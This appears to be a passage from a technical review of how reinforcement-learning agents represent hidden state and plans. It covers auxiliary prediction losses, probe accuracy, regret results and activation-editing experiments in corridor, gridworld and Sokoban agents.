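True state labels are rarely available outside a simulator, so Allchin also tried to teach the state through observations. On mod_5, the agent received one extra symbol per step, which identified the machine's current state with probability β and was otherwise random. An auxiliary loss trained the network to predict each extra symbol before it appeared.

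At β = 0.1, a single symbol is a very weak clue to the state. If there is one symbol for each of the five states, the correct one appears 28 per cent of the time and each of the others 18 per cent. The channel also doesn't raise the best achievable return, since the ordinary symbols already determine the state.

| Training on mod_5 | Competence | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|
| Extra symbols are pure noise, with prediction loss | 0.50 | 0.14 |
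| Informative symbols (β = 0.1), no prediction loss | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Informative symbols, with prediction loss | 0.93 | 0.47 |

Nearly all of the improvement in return came from the observations. That comparison doesn't isolate the representation, because new observations could improve memory and action choice separately. The prediction loss is a cleaner test because it leaves the observations unchanged. It raised the probe gap by 0.09 but competence by only 0.03, which is less than the spread between seeds. Competence rose more, from 0.61 to 0.80, on episodes of 65 to 128 symbols, which are much longer than the training episodes of 4 to 32. Small errors in tracking the state may matter more when they have longer to accumulate.

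The noise condition is a useful control because its auxiliary loss gives the agent nothing useful to learn. Competence stayed at the level of ordinary PPO, so merely adding a prediction task didn't help. A simpler loss, based on predicting the ordinary symbol at the current step, gave no improvement on parity or mod_3 and sometimes lowered reward.

Allchin also changed the reward. At each step, the agent received an additional

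F = γΦ(q′) − Φ(q)

where q and q′ are the machine's states before and after the step, and Φ is the best achievable success rate from a state. Most of these terms cancel over an episode, so they don't change which policy is best, but they give the agent earlier feedback on its choices. The probe gap reached 0.30 on parity and 0.35 on mod_3, about as high as in agents taught the true state. In this experiment the causal direction is reversed: better feedback on control led the network to encode the state, without any state labels. The extra reward does depend on the true state, however, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary end-of-episode reward would be enough.

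### Remembering several cues at once

Wang (2026), in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, used a task in which partial knowledge of the hidden state does not help. An agent sees a series of early cues mixed with irrelevant ones, walks down a corridor and picks one of two actions at a fork. The correct action depends on the product of k hidden events, each +1 or −1 and each matching its own cue 90 per cent of the time. The best possible success rate is (1 + 0.8ᵏ)/2, or 0.82 for two events and 0.756 for three. An agent that has lost even one of the relevant cues can only guess, so its regret is 0.32 with two events and 0.256 with three.

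Wang compared two kinds of recurrent PPO agent with the same network and the same budget for evidence. One used its whole budget to observe whether episodes had succeeded. The other used part of its budget to observe the values of the hidden events after some episodes, and an auxiliary loss trained its memory to predict those events. Regrets are averages over the middle half of ten randomly generated versions of each task.

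| Corridor task | Outcomes only | Also taught the hidden events |
|---|---|---|
| Two events | 0.320 | 0.000 |
| Three events | 0.256 | 0.066 |
| Two events, longer corridor | 0.320 | 0.003 |
| Agent may pay to reveal one event before acting | 0.250 | 0.035 |

The agents trained on outcomes never did better than guessing, even with four times as many episodes. In the tasks with no option to reveal an event, a linear probe for the product of the relevant cues scored 0.50 to 0.55 on their memory states and at least 0.998 on those of the agents taught the events. The cause seems to be that outcomes are harder to learn from than events. The outcome is correlated only with the product of all the relevant cues, whereas each event is correlated with its own cue, so the network can learn the cues one at a time. When Wang trained the same network without reinforcement learning, it solved all ten versions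 of the two-event and three-event tasks with event labels and none with outcome labels.

The three-event task also shows that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee good action choice. If an agent picks the better action with probability x, its regret is 0.512(1 − x). A regret of 0.066 means it chose correctly only about 87 per cent of the time, even though a linear probe could identify the better action almost perfectly. In the standard version, the part of the network that picks actions also received the predicted events as input. Without that input, the probe did just as well, but regret rose to 0.111, which corresponds to about 78 per cent correct choices.

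The event labels didn't always help. With a single event, both agents solved the task. Agents that had the event labels but were rewarded for following an irrelevant hint did no better than guessing. In a gridworld where the agent had to find the cues first, the labels gave no statistically significant gain. With the total training budget held equal, agents without the labels had lower average regret in one task (0.114 against 0.196). Even agents that learned the outcome of every episode solved only two of ten versions of the other gridworld task, so exploration was probably the main obstacle.

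Wang repeated the corridor comparison with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 language model, which read the cues as lines of a sensor log. Event labels lowered regret by about 0.2 with either two or three events. Probe accuracy with event labels was 0.95 in both cases, while the model trained on outcomes reached 0.61 with two events and 0.50 with three.

### Better representations without better returns

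An agent can act optimally even with a poor representation of its belief. Kuo (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, trained agents on families of tasks with added modules that learn to predict future observations. The modules brought the agents' memory states closer to the exact belief on a wide range of tasks, including tasks where agents without the modules already acted optimally. They improved the policy only on difficult tasks that required the agent to seek out information. This fits the bandit and maze results, where acting optimally required much less than the full belief.

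The content of the auxiliary target matters too. Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on 60 gridworld tasks with hidden rules to predict a short text giving their position, goal, current subgoal, last action and inventory. The auxiliary loss improved performance on all 15 medium tasks and 40 per cent of the hard ones. It made no difference on the easy tasks, which ordinary PPO also solved, or on the hardest, which neither method could solve. On one medium task, agents that predicted their position and last action did well, but agents that learned to predict only the goal and subgoal had a return of around 0.1, apparently because knowing the hidden goal wasn't enough to reach it.

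*Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports better play in pursuit games and simulated football after agents learned to predict their teammates' movements and rewards. It compares these agents with agents trained by other multi-agent methods, so differences between the methods may account for part of the gain.

In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) found no consistent relation between the information agents encoded and their return. They applied several training objectives to three algorithms on the 16 video games of the Procgen benchmark. One objective, which arranges activations by differences in value, usually increased information about value but generally lowered performance. Predicting how the game changes helped two of the three algorithms. Training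 on altered versions of the images hardly changed the measured information but improved scores for all three.

The researchers also measured two kinds of information about how successive activations are related, and found no significant correlation between the sum of the two and performance. This is evidence against the idea that more information about the environment always makes an agent better. It is weaker evidence against the graded claim, which concerns only the information the task requires, because none of these measures was designed to isolate that information.

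### What else an auxiliary loss changes

An auxiliary loss changes the network's weights throughout training, so it can affect return in ways besides the facts the network learns from it. Nasir and colleagues found that activations in ordinary PPO agents came to vary along fewer and fewer directions, and that their auxiliary loss prevented this. A network with more varied activations may learn any task more easily. Better performance could also cause the more varied activations, since they note that this variety increases when an agent learns to complete its task.

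The loss can also change the agent's experience. Garcin and colleagues used separate networks for the actor, which picks actions, and the critic, which estimates value. Objectives applied only to the critic changed what information the actor's observations contained. A probe could then score higher because the agent visits different situations, so off-policy probing matters as much here as it does for correlations.

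Wang addressed part of the problem by training another agent with an auxiliary loss for predicting its next observation. Its regret stayed within 0.001 of that of the agent without an auxiliary loss. Together with Allchin's noise condition, this makes it unlikely that just any additional loss would have produced the gains. But neither control matches the difficulty of the real target. In Allchin's testbed, a stricter control would train the agent to predict the state of an unrelated machine driven by the same symbols, which would require just as much memory but teach nothing useful for the task. If return improved only when the agent predicted the real machine's state, the content of the representation would be the likely reason.

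With such controls, auxiliary-loss experiments can show that a lack of information limited a particular agent on a particular task, but not that every good agent needs that information, because another training method might find a policy that does without it. In Wang's corridor tasks, the need for a relevant cue can be derived from the task's probabilities, because an agent that has lost the cue can do no better than guess.

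### Editing the state of a hidden machine

Editing a trained network avoids the side effects of further training. Allchin shifted the agent's activations along the probe's direction for a different machine state, then checked whether the agent switched to the action appropriate to that state. For comparison, Allchin also made shifts of equal size in random directions.

In seven policies trained with an auxiliary loss to encode the state, changing the representation changed the action as predicted in 32 to 68 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 21 per cent for changes in random directions. These policies therefore used the state they encoded. But the loss had trained them to make the state readable, so we can't infer from this result whether policies trained only on reward would use it.

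Allchin tested five such policies on a task where the agent wins if the last three symbols are 101. The state was highly decodable, but the agents controlled the machine poorly. The edits worked in 4 to 47 per cent of cases, and random shifts worked in 4 to 7 per cent. The edits worked more often than random shifts in three of the five seeds, so the decodable state affected actions in those runs, but they had no detectable effect in the other two.

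A failed edit is hard to interpret. A network may encode the state in two places but use only one of them to select actions. If the probe finds the other, editing along the probe's direction will have no effect even though the agent uses the state. The edit can also fail because it is too small or because it produces activations that never occur in normal play.

Using random directions of the same size doesn't fully solve this problem. Suppose activations normally vary by about 1 unit along the state direction but by 0.01 units along a random one. A shift of 1 unit is then ordinary along the state direction but about 100 times the normal variation along the random one. A better test would take a real episode in which the machine is in the other state and copy over the part of its activations that the probe uses, although this can still create combinations that never occur naturally.

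### Editing a plan in Sokoban

Bush and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence that editing an agent's representations can redirect it. Their probes decode the Sokoban agent's plans, not hidden state. For each square, they predict the direction in which a box will next be pushed off it and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, with "never" as a possible answer to each.

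The researchers designed 200 levels where the agent can take a short or a long route to the boxes, and another 200 where it can push one box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent chooses the short route. The researchers added the probe's "never" vector to the agent's memory at squares on the short route, and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates for each of the network's three layers.

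| Edited layer | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors worked better than random vectors of similar size in every layer. But the random vectors still diverted the agent's path about 30 per cent of the time, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points, so disrupting the right squares is sometimes enough to change the route. When Bush and colleagues varied the strength of the edit, very weak and very strong edits succeeded less often. They attribute the failures at high strength to activations outside the normal range.

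Another experiment came closest to raising return by editing a representation. It used 200 other levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor and makes the puzzle unsolvable. The agent solved none of them unless it had extra steps to compute before moving. Adding a vector representing either a future step into the corridor or a push of the box out of the way led the agent to solve levels it otherwise failed. The two edits worked best in different layers. In the second layer, editing the agent's path was highly successful, but editing the box's route did no better than adding random vectors.

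The evidence for earlier stages of training is only correlational. Bush and colleagues compared how well plans decoded at the start and end of five waiting steps predicted the agent's later moves. The agent began to improve its plan over these steps early in training, at about the same time as waiting began to help it solve puzzles. The reported edits are to the trained agent, so they don't show whether plans already guided behaviour at earlier checkpoints.

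### Does a successful edit prove that the agent has a model?

Richens and colleagues warn that using such edits to establish that an agent has a world model "risks circular reasoning". The usual argument is that an agent has a model if changing its representation of the world makes it act as though the world had changed. To change its behaviour appropriately, the agent must act competently after the intervention. But Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that agents with low regret under a wide enough range of interventions must already have a causal model, so assuming this competence means assuming much of the conclusion.

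The objection is weaker when researchers measure the response to an edit instead of assuming it. Allchin's edits had no detectable effect in two of five policies, so the test did not guarantee a positive result. Competence still affects how researchers should score such a test. If an agent takes the right action in some state only 60 per cent of the time, perfectly changing its representation to that state should produce that action equally often. It is therefore fairer to compare the edited agent's behaviour with its own behaviour when the machine is really in that state than with the ideal action.

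Edits can show that a decoded variable influences an agent's choices, and roughly where in the network it does so. Testing whether good performance requires that variable means removing the information and measuring return over whole episodes. In the 50-step corridor, if an edit leaves so little of the cue that the best possible probe is right only 75 per cent of the time, the agent's competence can't exceed 0.74. If the agent does better than that, the cue must have survived somewhere that the probe did not read.
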